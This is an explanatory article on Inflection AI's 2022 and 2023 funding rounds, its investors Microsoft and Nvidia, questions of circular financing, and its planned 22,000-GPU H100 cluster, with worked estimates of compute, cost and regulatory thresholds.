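# Inflection AI's funding rounds, its backing from Microsoft and Nvidia, and its 22,000-GPU cluster

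## Inflection AI and its two funding rounds, 2022 and 2023

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company based in Palo Alto, California. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022, and its first product was Pi, a free chatbot that makes conversation and gives advice. The company raised $225 million in its first year and another $1.3 billion in June 2023. It planned to use the second sum to build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, which it described as the largest AI cluster in the world. In March 2024 Microsoft, one of its investors, hired most of its staff.

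### The founders and the product

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He took leave from it in 2019 after several employees accused him of bullying, then spent two years working on AI products and policy at Google. In January 2022 he joined Greylock Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm where Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was a partner. Inflection started inside Greylock. In the founding announcement, published by Greylock in March 2022, Suleyman described a consumer products company that Greylock would help as well as lend its name to. Simonyan, who became chief scientist, had led DeepMind's team on scaling up deep learning and before that had designed VGGNet, a well-known image-recognition network.

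Suleyman stayed at Greylock as a venture partner and Hoffman as a full-time general partner. Konrad reported in Forbes in May 2023 (*Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*) that Hoffman was giving Inflection about one day a week and that the company had about 30 employees. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' returns.

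Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out that same month. It asked users questions, remembered earlier parts of a conversation and avoided tasks such as writing code. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Pi or its successors would probably become a paid subscription, reasoning that a company whose users pay doesn't need to sell their data or attention. Inflection did not set a date or price. Until it began charging, investors had to cover its costs, the largest of which was computing.

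### What the money had to buy

Pi ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. The learning consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. Developers do this work on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel; in 2023 Nvidia's leading GPU for data centers was the H100. A single GPU would need far too long, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one training run. What the cluster delivers is a simple product:

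training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU × running time × utilization

Speed here means FLOP per second, and one exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is always below 100 percent, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

The word "compute" also refers more loosely to computing capacity. Developers need it again after training, every time a user sends the chatbot a message. Compute is one of a model developer's most significant costs, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision by the UK competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), on Microsoft's deal of that year.

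A startup can pay for compute with cash, or an investor can supply it as cloud credit, which is prepaid use of the investor's own computing services. A dollar of credit is worth less to the startup than a dollar of cash, because it cannot be spent on salaries or with a competing provider. If the investor's machines would otherwise have stood idle, that dollar of credit costs the investor only what it takes to run them.

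### The first round: $225 million

A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission made the first round public in May 2022. The filing gave the amount, $225 million, but did not name the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Inflection AI raises $225M in funding* (2022) noted that the filing described the money as an equity investment. CNBC could not find a valuation. Greylock had told CNBC in March that it was investing, but had not said how much. CNBC expected much of the money to go on salaries for AI experts, and by then two former Google Brain researchers and an engineering manager from Meta had joined.

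Inflection AI (2023) named its first-round investors more than a year later, in the press release for the second round. It listed Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt, Mike Schroepfer, Demis Hassabis, the musician Will.i.am, and the investment firms Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Schroepfer is a former chief technology officer of Meta. Hassabis is a more surprising investor because he was running DeepMind, a competitor that was by then part of Google. Microsoft's investment matters most for what followed, because it made the company a shareholder almost from the start, well before Inflection had anything to sell. The release did not give amounts for individual investors.

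Inflection confirmed to Konrad that it regarded the $225 million as a "seed round", the usual term for a startup's first and smallest financing. Konrad thought the round was far too large for the term, but added that companies now needed about that much money to start training large models. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $1 billion by that point.

In March 2023, before Inflection released Pi, the Financial Times reported that Suleyman and Hoffman were seeking up to $675 million more. Inflection declined to comment on the report. The second round later closed at almost twice the reported figure.

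### The second round: $1.3 billion

Inflection announced the round on June 29, 2023. It named Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and Nvidia as the lead investors, with Nvidia the only new investor among them, and said it had raised $1.525 billion since its founding. The company had about 35 employees, so the round came to roughly $37 million per employee. Suleyman said at the Collision technology conference that day that the funding would mainly go into computing power for a stronger model, according to Nishant and Hu of Reuters.

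Nearly every account of the round gives a valuation of $4 billion, a number Inflection never published. Nishant and Hu, Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* (2023), and Konrad's Forbes article *Inflection AI, The Year-Old Startup Behind Chatbot Pi, Raises $1.3 Billion* (2023) all relied on an unnamed source, who may have been the same person each time. The reports also don't specify whether the $4 billion included the new money. The investors bought 32.5 percent of the company (1.3/4) if it did, or about 25 percent (1.3/5.3) if it did not. Either share is consistent with Inflection's statement to Konrad that the company and Suleyman remained majority shareholders.

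The figure also calls for some caution because of who the investors were. Suleyman told Konrad that the group, mostly existing investors, had proposed the round themselves. When insiders set the price, they also mark up shares they already hold. The only new investor Inflection named was Nvidia, whose chips it was about to order. Suleyman said the company had been "overwhelmed with offers" after Pi's launch. Competing bids would have been a real test of the price, but he gave no names or terms.

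Nishant and Hu reported that the $1.3 billion was a mix of cash and cloud credit, but Bloomberg noted that Inflection had not disclosed the split. Suleyman declined to give it to Konrad, saying only that a "very, very large chunk" was in dollars and that Inflection had all the cash it needed. The reports do not identify who supplied the credit. Microsoft is the most likely supplier, because it ran Azure, a large cloud business, and Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* described Microsoft as Inflection's cloud provider.

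The CMA recorded that Microsoft took part in Inflection's fundraising rounds and also provided a line of credit, which is a standing offer to lend up to a set limit. Neither announcement mentioned the line of credit. Unlike cloud credit, money drawn from it has to be repaid. The original agreement restricted what Inflection could use the funds for, and Microsoft lifted those restrictions in March 2024. The CMA redacted the amount and the permitted purpose from its published decision. Inflection may have been allowed to spend the money only on Azure, but that is a guess. The decision also gives no date for the original agreement, so the line of credit may or may not have been part of the June 2023 deal.

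### What the backers stood to gain

Gates was attracted to the product, or to what it might become. In May 2023 he told an audience in San Francisco that whoever won the race to build a personal agent would take users away from search engines, office software and Amazon. Shin and Kahn (2023), in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I*, quoted this prediction and noted that Pi was much more limited than such an agent, and also more limited than several competing chatbots. An investor in June 2023 was therefore paying for the team and its next models.

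Nvidia received shares in Inflection and could expect much of the company's spending to turn into orders for H100s. Those orders would come through CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia GPUs and rents them out, and which was building the cluster with Inflection. VentureBeat noted that Nvidia and CoreWeave had already worked on the H100 cluster Inflection was then using, and that Inflection had helped Nvidia set records on MLPerf, an industry test of how fast hardware trains AI models. Inflection's famous founder and record-breaking cluster also made the young company good advertising for the new chip.

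Microsoft's position was more unusual because it was already OpenAI's main backer. It had put billions of dollars into OpenAI since 2019, supplied its computing and built its own Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. Inflection competed with both OpenAI and Copilot. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, interpreted Microsoft's interest in Suleyman's team and its $16 million investment in the French developer Mistral as signs that it did not want to depend on OpenAI alone. That interpretation came after the 2024 deal and may attribute too much foresight to the earlier investments. A simpler possible motive at the time was that a cloud company earns money from AI developers whichever of them wins. On an earnings call before the second round, Microsoft named Inflection among the "leading AI startups" training models on its infrastructure, and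 its *Annual Report 2023* (2023) told shareholders the same.

Hoffman was a co-founder and board member of Inflection, a personal investor in both rounds, and a general partner at Greylock, which had also invested in the company. He had been a director of Microsoft since 2017 and sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, so for about a year he helped govern two competing model developers and the largest backer of one of them. When he resigned from OpenAI's board, he cited possible conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and his role at Inflection, according to GeekWire. Robison cites a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI had asked Hoffman to leave and that he was privately unhappy about it.

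He kept the Microsoft seat. In *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, Meyer (2023) asked corporate governance specialists about the conflict, and two of them thought he should give up one of the two positions. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," said Charles Elson of the University of Delaware. The usual remedy is recusal, where a director leaves the room when the conflict comes up. Nell Minow of the advisory firm ValueEdge doubted that this could work here, since AI touched every part of Microsoft's strategy and the conflict would not be limited to a single vote.

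David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, defended such directors. He told Meyer that companies often invite them because they know the field, and that the region has long prospered from knowledge passing between firms. Berger conceded that the same closeness can contribute to monopolies and bubbles. Neither Hoffman nor Microsoft commented.

The arrangement was apparently legal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the US law against shared directors, applies only to competitors whose capital and competing sales exceed set thresholds. Pi was free, so those sales were probably below the threshold. Meyer says the arrangement was legal because the law covers only competitors that are both publicly traded, but the statute has no such requirement. In 2026, Microsoft announced that Hoffman would leave its board at that year's annual meeting. Kachwala reported that the decision was not due to any disagreement.

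Suleyman rejected the idea that the investors had bought influence. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) quotes him calling the financing "a very traditional round". He said the deal transferred no intellectual property and left Inflection free to work with whomever it liked. The best evidence for this is that Inflection took the cluster, its largest project, to CoreWeave, even though it was an Azure customer and Microsoft was a shareholder. The CMA's account of the credit line fits his claim less well, because the loan's uses were restricted, though the restrictions may not have limited Inflection's choice of commercial partners. Even if no single investor could give Inflection orders, it could still depend heavily on two suppliers. Suleyman praised both in the same remarks, calling Microsoft "our anchor".

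### Circular financing

A deal is circular when a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier records revenue that it partly funded, and outsiders may mistake the sale for independent demand. Nvidia's investment in the round followed this pattern with one extra step, because Inflection paid CoreWeave, which bought chips from Nvidia.

How much this matters depends on Nvidia's share of the round, which Inflection did not disclose. As an illustration, if the five named investors had contributed equally and in cash, Nvidia would have put in $260 million, and 20 cents of every dollar of new money that Inflection spent on Nvidia chips would have been Nvidia's own. The other 80 cents would have come from Microsoft and three rich individuals, none of whom were in the business of selling GPUs. The investment may well have enlarged Inflection's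 order, but Inflection was already using H100s before Nvidia became a shareholder.

The charge is stronger against the cloud credit, where the loop has only two members. The provider gives the startup computing time in exchange for shares, and when the startup uses that time, the provider can point to a busy customer. No outside buyer has to spend any money. If Microsoft supplied the credit, it could have paid for some of the Azure use that Microsoft presented to shareholders as a sign of demand. It cannot have paid for all of it, because Inflection also had cash to spend. The size of the loop depends on the split between cash and credit, which Suleyman declined to give.

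Few people raised the objection in 2023, when talk of a bubble was mostly about the size of the rounds. It became a standard criticism two years later, when much larger deals used the same structure. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to fill new data centers with Nvidia's GPUs. That November, Microsoft and Nvidia, the two corporate investors in Inflection's second round, agreed to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $350 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying Azure capacity that ran on Nvidia hardware.

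Those later agreements openly tied the investment to purchases, whereas Inflection announced no minimum order in return for Nvidia's money. By 2026, borrowing had also become a main source of funds for AI data centers, which exposed bondholders and private lenders to the risk that the customers would not earn enough. Inflection's only publicly known lender was Microsoft, and the startup's second round was little more than one percent of what Nvidia had proposed to invest in OpenAI.

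## The planned cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips

Only about a sixth of the planned cluster was running when Inflection AI announced the funding for it. On June 27, 2023, two days before that announcement, the company wrote in *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* that the cluster had "over 3,500" H100s and that it planned to expand the cluster dramatically over the next few months. In the funding announcement, it gave the target of 22,000 and wrote that the rollout was "actively under way".

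### What existed in June 2023, and whose it was

Inflection's announcement was easy to misread because it said that the company "is building" the cluster, but also that the cluster "develops a staggering 22 exaFLOPS", as if every chip were already running. Wccftech, in *Inflection AI Develops Supercomputer Equipped With 22,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, wrote that the machine "is equipped with" all 22,000 chips, but also that Inflection was still building it. Slashdot quoted the passage under the same headline. insideHPC, in *22,000 GPUs*, and Data Center Dynamics were clearer that this was a plan. Suleyman had also told Reuters, "We will be building a cluster of around 22,000 H100s."

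The best evidence for the smaller number is a result from 3,584 H100s on MLPerf, the industry speed test. Inflection, CoreWeave and Nvidia all publicized the result that week. Climateer Investing's *Chips* (2023), a repost of an EE Times article, adds that this was the most CoreWeave could make available at one time and that its full cluster was larger. A few more chips may have been in place, but nobody gave a count.

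Inflection called the machine "our cluster", while Nvidia described it as co-developed by Inflection and operated by CoreWeave. In *MLPerf Results*, CoreWeave presented it as part of its own cloud, built for Inflection, and thanked the startup for donating computing time for the test. CoreWeave very probably owned the chips, since its business is buying GPUs and renting them out, but none of the three companies said so explicitly. In *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*, Tom's Hardware placed the 3,584 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This looks like a mistake, perhaps made because Inflection was also an Azure customer.

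CoreWeave was preparing for clusters of about the planned size. Its co-founder Brian Venturo said that in the past customers could not get more than 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs in one place from one cloud provider, and that CoreWeave was now building sites with more than 20,000. He did not say which customers the sites were for.

### What the MLPerf result measured

The 3,584 chips finished a training task based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 10.94 minutes. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, made the task only a short part of a full training run because a full run would have been too expensive for most companies to enter.

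*MLPerf* (Kanter, 2023), a talk by the consortium's director, describes the procedure. The model has GPT-3's design and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each entrant starts from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after training on 12.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test measures how long the entrant then takes to train the model to a set accuracy at predicting unseen text, which requires about 1.3 billion more tokens.

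In the talk, Kanter put this at 0.4 percent of a full GPT-3 training. Kanter had put it at 0.3 percent in an earlier email, *Congratulations to Tiny and Training on new benchmarks and results!* (2023). The two figures seem to differ only in the number of tokens assumed for the full training. A member of the benchmark team divided 1.2 billion tokens by 400 billion, which gives 0.3 percent, but OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on 300 billion, which gives 0.4 percent. The same 3,584 chips would have needed almost two days for the full training at 0.4 percent, and about two and a half at 0.3 percent.

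The record also had little competition. Apart from Nvidia and CoreWeave, only Intel's Habana Labs entered the GPT-3 task, and Google, a regular in earlier rounds, did not take part. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the world's AI clusters rank, but better evidence that several thousand H100s could work together without losing much of their speed. Nvidia reported that going from 768 chips to 3,584 gave 89 percent of the speedup that perfect scaling would have given.

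The test also allows a rough check on utilization. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 1.3 billion tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Spread over 656 seconds, that is about 2.1 exaFLOPS. The 3,584 chips had a combined peak of 3.5 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, the usual setting for training in 2023, and twice that at 8-bit precision. Utilization was therefore 59 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 29 percent of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia's engineers ran parts of the task at 8-bit precision, so the fair number lies between the two, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large training run on these chips.

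None of these tests used 22,000 chips, a cluster six times as large. Keeping chips busy gets harder as their number grows, because each has to exchange results with more of the others. A later result was encouraging. In November 2023, according to Nvidia's *Acing the Test*, 10,752 H100s finished the same task in 3.9 minutes, which was 2.8 times as fast with three times the chips. Some of that speedup may have come from better software.

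### Where 22 exaFLOPS comes from

A computer can store a number in more or fewer bits (binary digits). With 64 bits it keeps about 16 significant figures, and with 16 bits only about three. Physical simulations usually need the longer format because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, and a chip can process short numbers much faster than long ones.

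For the H100 the gap is large. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputer hardware, lists its peak at 989.4 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic and 66.9 in 64-bit. Multiplying by the planned number of chips gives:

- 16-bit: 22,000 × 989.4 teraFLOPS = 21.8 exaFLOPS
- 64-bit: 22,000 × 66.9 teraFLOPS = 1.47 exaFLOPS

Inflection rounded the first number up to 22 exaFLOPS. Tom's Hardware gave 43.5 exaFLOPS for the same 16-bit precision, but that figure depends on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if the model has zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia's brochures often list the doubled speeds, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page marks them with an asterisk because they depend on sparsity. Developers don't normally train large models this way, so Inflection was right to publish the lower figure.

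### The claim of second place among supercomputers

Inflection estimated that its cluster would rank second, and "close to the top entry", on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations at 64-bit precision, a test called Linpack, rather than by their AI performance. The cluster would therefore have competed with its 1.47 exaFLOPS, not the figure of 22 exaFLOPS.

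The June 2023 TOP500 list ranked Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, first at 1.194 exaFLOPS and Japan's Fugaku second at 0.442 (TOP500, 2023). Both figures are measured speeds, while Inflection had only a theoretical peak to compare with them.

Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer placed third on the TOP500 list in November 2023. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* page lists it at 0.561 exaFLOPS, and Lockwood notes that the run used 14,400 H100s, or about 39 teraFLOPS per chip. At the same rate, Inflection's planned 22,000 chips would have scored 0.86 exaFLOPS.

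So the claim of second place holds up. The full cluster could have lost almost half of its estimated 0.86 exaFLOPS and still beaten Fugaku. "Close to the top entry" is more generous, since 0.86 is only 72 percent of Frontier's score. Data Center Dynamics had warned that Aurora, a new machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, would probably overtake the cluster once it started up. But it later reported that Aurora entered the November list at 0.585 exaFLOPS, so the full cluster would still have been second.

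All of this applies only to the planned cluster. The 3,584 chips that were running would have scored about 0.14 exaFLOPS, enough for sixth place in June 2023. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is the useful comparison for training a chatbot, the planned cluster would have been faster than even Frontier, whose peak Tom's Hardware gives as 14.5 exaFLOPS.

### "Three times more compute" than GPT-4

Suleyman also told Reuters that the 22,000 chips amounted to about three times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The comparison does not work as phrased because it sets a cluster's speed against a total amount of computation, which even a small cluster would exceed if it ran for long enough.

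He probably meant that the cluster would be three times as fast as the one OpenAI had used. OpenAI has not published its hardware, but the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described it in July 2023. According to a summary by Longport (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Matuschak (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS (the notes label this as 32-bit, but it is the 16-bit speed). That makes:

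- OpenAI's reported cluster: 25,000 × 312 teraFLOPS = 7.8 exaFLOPS
- Inflection's planned cluster: 21.8 exaFLOPS, or 2.8 times as much

Suleyman's "three times" is therefore about right as a ratio of peak speeds, provided the report about OpenAI's chips is correct. The report's figures are at least consistent with each other. Longport's summary gives a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP at 32 to 36 percent utilization, and 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 34 percent would perform 2.2 × 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which it marks as low-precision. It based this estimate on training hardware and duration, so the figure may well depend on the same leaked details and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

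### How long training would have taken

With a total for GPT-4 and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the formula for training compute gives a time:

2.1 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (21.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days

If the H100s had reached only GPT-4's reported 34 percent, the run would have taken 33 days. The table compares the planned cluster with the part that was running in June 2023.

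| | 3,584 H100s, running | 22,000 H100s, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16-bit | 3.5 exaFLOPS | 21.8 exaFLOPS |
| Peak speed at 64-bit | 0.24 exaFLOPS | 1.47 exaFLOPS |
| Estimated TOP500 score | 0.14 exaFLOPS | 0.86 exaFLOPS |
| Time for a GPT-4-sized run at 40% utilization | 171 days | 28 days |

The smaller cluster could thus also have trained a model of GPT-4's size, in a little under six months. The expansion would have shortened that time and made larger training runs more practical. A model with ten times GPT-4's training compute would have occupied all 22,000 chips for about nine months, which is long but feasible.

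The cluster was too small to repeat the jump in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the totals in Matuschak's notes, GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and training a model with another increase of that size would have taken the cluster more than five years. Data centers have since become large enough for such a jump. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, compared with one for Inflection's full cluster.

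These times are also possible only if every chip works on one run without interruption. Inflection would have needed some chips to run Pi for its users and others for experiments, and hardware fails regularly in a cluster this size. Real runs would have taken longer, and how much longer depends on how popular Pi became.

### What it would have cost

Neither Inflection nor CoreWeave published a price for the cluster. Tom's Hardware noted in 2023 that an H100 sold for more than $30,000, so the chips alone would have cost about $660 million. It expected the cluster, with servers and other equipment, to cost most of the $1.3 billion Inflection had just raised. A buyer of 22,000 chips would probably have received a discount. More importantly, this estimate assumes that Inflection bought the hardware. If CoreWeave bought it, Inflection only had to pay rent.

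The purchase price still helps to estimate the rent. If the complete cluster cost CoreWeave $1 billion and the company had to recover that in four years, it needed $250 million a year, or about $1.30 per chip per hour. The rent also had to cover electricity, staff, loan interest and a profit. Electricity is the smaller part of these additions. Wccftech put the cluster's power draw at 31 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 11 cents per chip per hour.

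A rent of $2 per chip-hour is then a plausible low estimate for a customer willing to sign for several years:

22,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $385 million a year

At that rate, $1.3 billion would have paid for the full cluster for a little over three years if Inflection had spent it on nothing else. At $4, it would have lasted about 20 months. At the lower rate, a training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost around $30 million, compared with the $63 million that Longport's summary gives for GPT-4. A run ten times as large would have cost about $300 million.

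The round was therefore big enough to rent the cluster and train at least one model well beyond GPT-4. How comfortably it covered the cost depends on how much of the round was cash, because Inflection could not have paid CoreWeave with Azure credit.

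## What the cluster meant for the race to build the strongest models

Inflection could afford to train a model well beyond GPT-4, but so could several much larger companies. It still claimed to lead in hardware, describing 22,000 H100s in one cluster as "truly unprecedented" in its funding announcement.

### Whether it was the largest

The best-documented rival was Meta's Research SuperCluster, which Meta (2023) had announced was complete six weeks before Inflection's announcement, with 16,000 A100s and almost 5 exaFLOPS. Inflection's finished cluster would have been more than four times as fast with about 38 percent more chips, because its H100s were a newer generation. On the day of Inflection's announcement, though, Meta's machine was faster, since the H100s that Inflection is known to have had running came to only 3.5 exaFLOPS.

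Google was already advertising H100s in larger numbers. *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI* (Kim and Kleban, 2023) introduced the company's new rental systems in May. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils A3 supercomputer VMs capable of scaling to 26,000 Nvidia H100*, they could grow to 26,000 chips and 26 exaFLOPS, but only by pooling several data centers. Distance slows the exchange of results between chips, so Inflection had a fair reason to leave A3 out of the comparison. The 26,000 was also a maximum, and Google may not have installed that many by then.

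Microsoft's and OpenAI's clusters are harder to compare with Inflection's. Silicon UK noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its current cluster, and that Nvidia had spoken in November 2022 of putting "tens of thousands" of GPUs into Azure. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 already outnumbered the chips Inflection planned, though each was about a third as fast. Some scientific machines also had more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs in 2019.

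The claim fails if "largest" means the number of chips. It is plausible for speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but neither Inflection nor anyone else outside the big companies could check it. Even in 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that their public data on about 500 AI supercomputers covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. They also noted that Google publishes little about where it uses its own AI chips, called TPUs.

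Any lead the cluster gave Inflection would have been short. In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and was already training Llama 3 on one of them (Meta, 2024). It aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. At the retail price of $30,000 each, those chips would have cost about $10.5 billion, almost seven times as much as Inflection had raised in total.

### "An order of magnitude larger" than GPT-4

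At the Collision conference, Suleyman said the cluster would let Inflection train models "at least an order of magnitude larger" than GPT-4, as Shin and Kahn reported. He did not specify whether he meant larger in training compute or in number of parameters, which is an important distinction.

Training a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have kept the full cluster busy for about nine months. Training one with ten times the parameters would take much more compute, because developers usually increase the amount of training text along with the size of the model. With ten times the text too, the run would need a hundred times the compute, or more than seven years on the same cluster. Suleyman's promise was realistic only if he meant compute, or if he was willing to train a huge model on relatively little text.

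### The case for taking Inflection seriously

Pi gave little hint of these ambitions, but a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, was titled *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The post argued that Inflection belonged with Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic because of its compute, its valuation, the quality of its current model and its plans to train frontier models.

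The author meant the comparison partly as a warning. They thought Inflection put less effort into safety than the other companies, and that it did not seem to have a sizable safety team or to acknowledge threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

To support the point about compute, the author estimated Inflection's current capacity in three ways, and the answers differed by a factor of about 50:

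- Multiplying 3,600 H100s by 10,000 teraFLOPS each gave 36 exaFLOPS. A commenter replied that an H100 delivers 1,000 teraFLOPS or less, which reduces the estimate to 3.6.
- Inflection expected to be able to train GPT-4 in four months once it had tripled its cluster. This implied 0.67 exaFLOPS, or 1.7 after another commenter allowed for 40 percent utilization.
- Treating the 11-minute MLPerf result as equivalent to training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gave 2.3 exaFLOPS. This was a guess, and the author admitted to not knowing what the benchmark result meant.

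The center of the estimated range was about 4 exaFLOPS. This is close to the 3.5 exaFLOPS peak of the chips then running, mostly because the errors in the estimate offset each other.

People who replied were more skeptical of the company than of its hardware. One commenter accepted that Inflection "definitely has the compute" but considered Suleyman an unreliable source who hyped future models, and noted that the technical paper on Inflection's first model was very short and mostly benchmark results. They expected Inflection to have less influence than OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta. Someone else quoted Suleyman calling strict licensing and regulation of AI inevitable, apparently as a sign that the company took the risks seriously. Another person replied that the remark was too vague to be informative.

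An April 2024 note on the post withdrew the prediction because of Inflection's breakup. The post had been right about Inflection's resources, but most of its evidence concerned those resources, which a company of a few dozen people with rented chips could lose quickly.

### What Inflection said about safety

Inflection AI's own account was more favorable. *Inflection-2* (2023), the announcement of its second model, stated that very large models demand special care and that the safety team made sure they were "rigorously evaluated". The announcement gave neither the size of the team nor any safety test results, so it does little to answer the LessWrong author's complaint.

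Inflection also wrote that it had been the first to sign the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023. The White House presented seven signatories together: Inflection, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test models before release and to protect model weights (a trained model's parameters) against theft. Inflection was by far the smallest of the seven, and its inclusion suggests that the US government also saw it as a frontier developer.

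The commitments may not have applied to much of what Inflection later released. The ones about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. By Inflection's own rankings, none of its models was that strong.

### The reporting thresholds of October 2023

Three months later the US government added a legal duty that depended on compute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Until the Commerce Department worked out its own definitions, companies had to report to the government in either of these cases:

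- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations of training compute. The company had to report its training plans, its security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (100 exaFLOPS), in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The company had to report the location and the total computing power.

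Inflection called its cluster the world's largest, but it was too small to fall under the order's reporting requirement. At 16-bit precision, the full cluster would have reached 22 percent of the cluster threshold, and a company would have needed about 101,000 H100s to cross it. The order did not specify a precision, and at 8 bits the share doubles to 44 percent. Even the highest figure published for the cluster, the 87.1 exaFLOPS that Tom's Hardware gave for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is below the threshold.

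The cluster was still large enough to train a model that Inflection would have had to report. At 40 percent utilization, all 22,000 chips would have reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about four and a half months. A model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute would have used about twice that many operations. Because the reporting duty also covered planned training, Inflection might have had to file a report before starting such a run.

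President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By the 16-bit count, the cluster rule ended just as it was becoming relevant. Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, almost exactly the threshold. It reached 200,000 four weeks after the revocation, according to Epoch AI.

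A June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead set up a voluntary framework. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking and other cyber capabilities. The order rules out mandatory licensing under that framework and contains no compute threshold, so a cluster like Inflection's would not be considered.

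### What the compute produced

Inflection announced three main models before Microsoft hired its staff, and none came close to the scale Suleyman had promised. The table compares them with that promise and with a later plan. The comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and rests on the assumption that "larger" meant more training compute.

| | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
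|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 (June 2023) | about 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4% |
| Inflection-2 (November 2023) | about 10^25 FLOP | 48% |
| Inflection-2.5 (March 2024) | about 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% |
| Next model, as planned in November 2023 | about 10^26 FLOP | 5 times |
| Suleyman's promise of June 2023 | at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 times |

Pi ran on Inflection-1 at the time of the second funding round. Inflection said the model beat GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, on a range of tasks, but Shin and Kahn noted that it trailed GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

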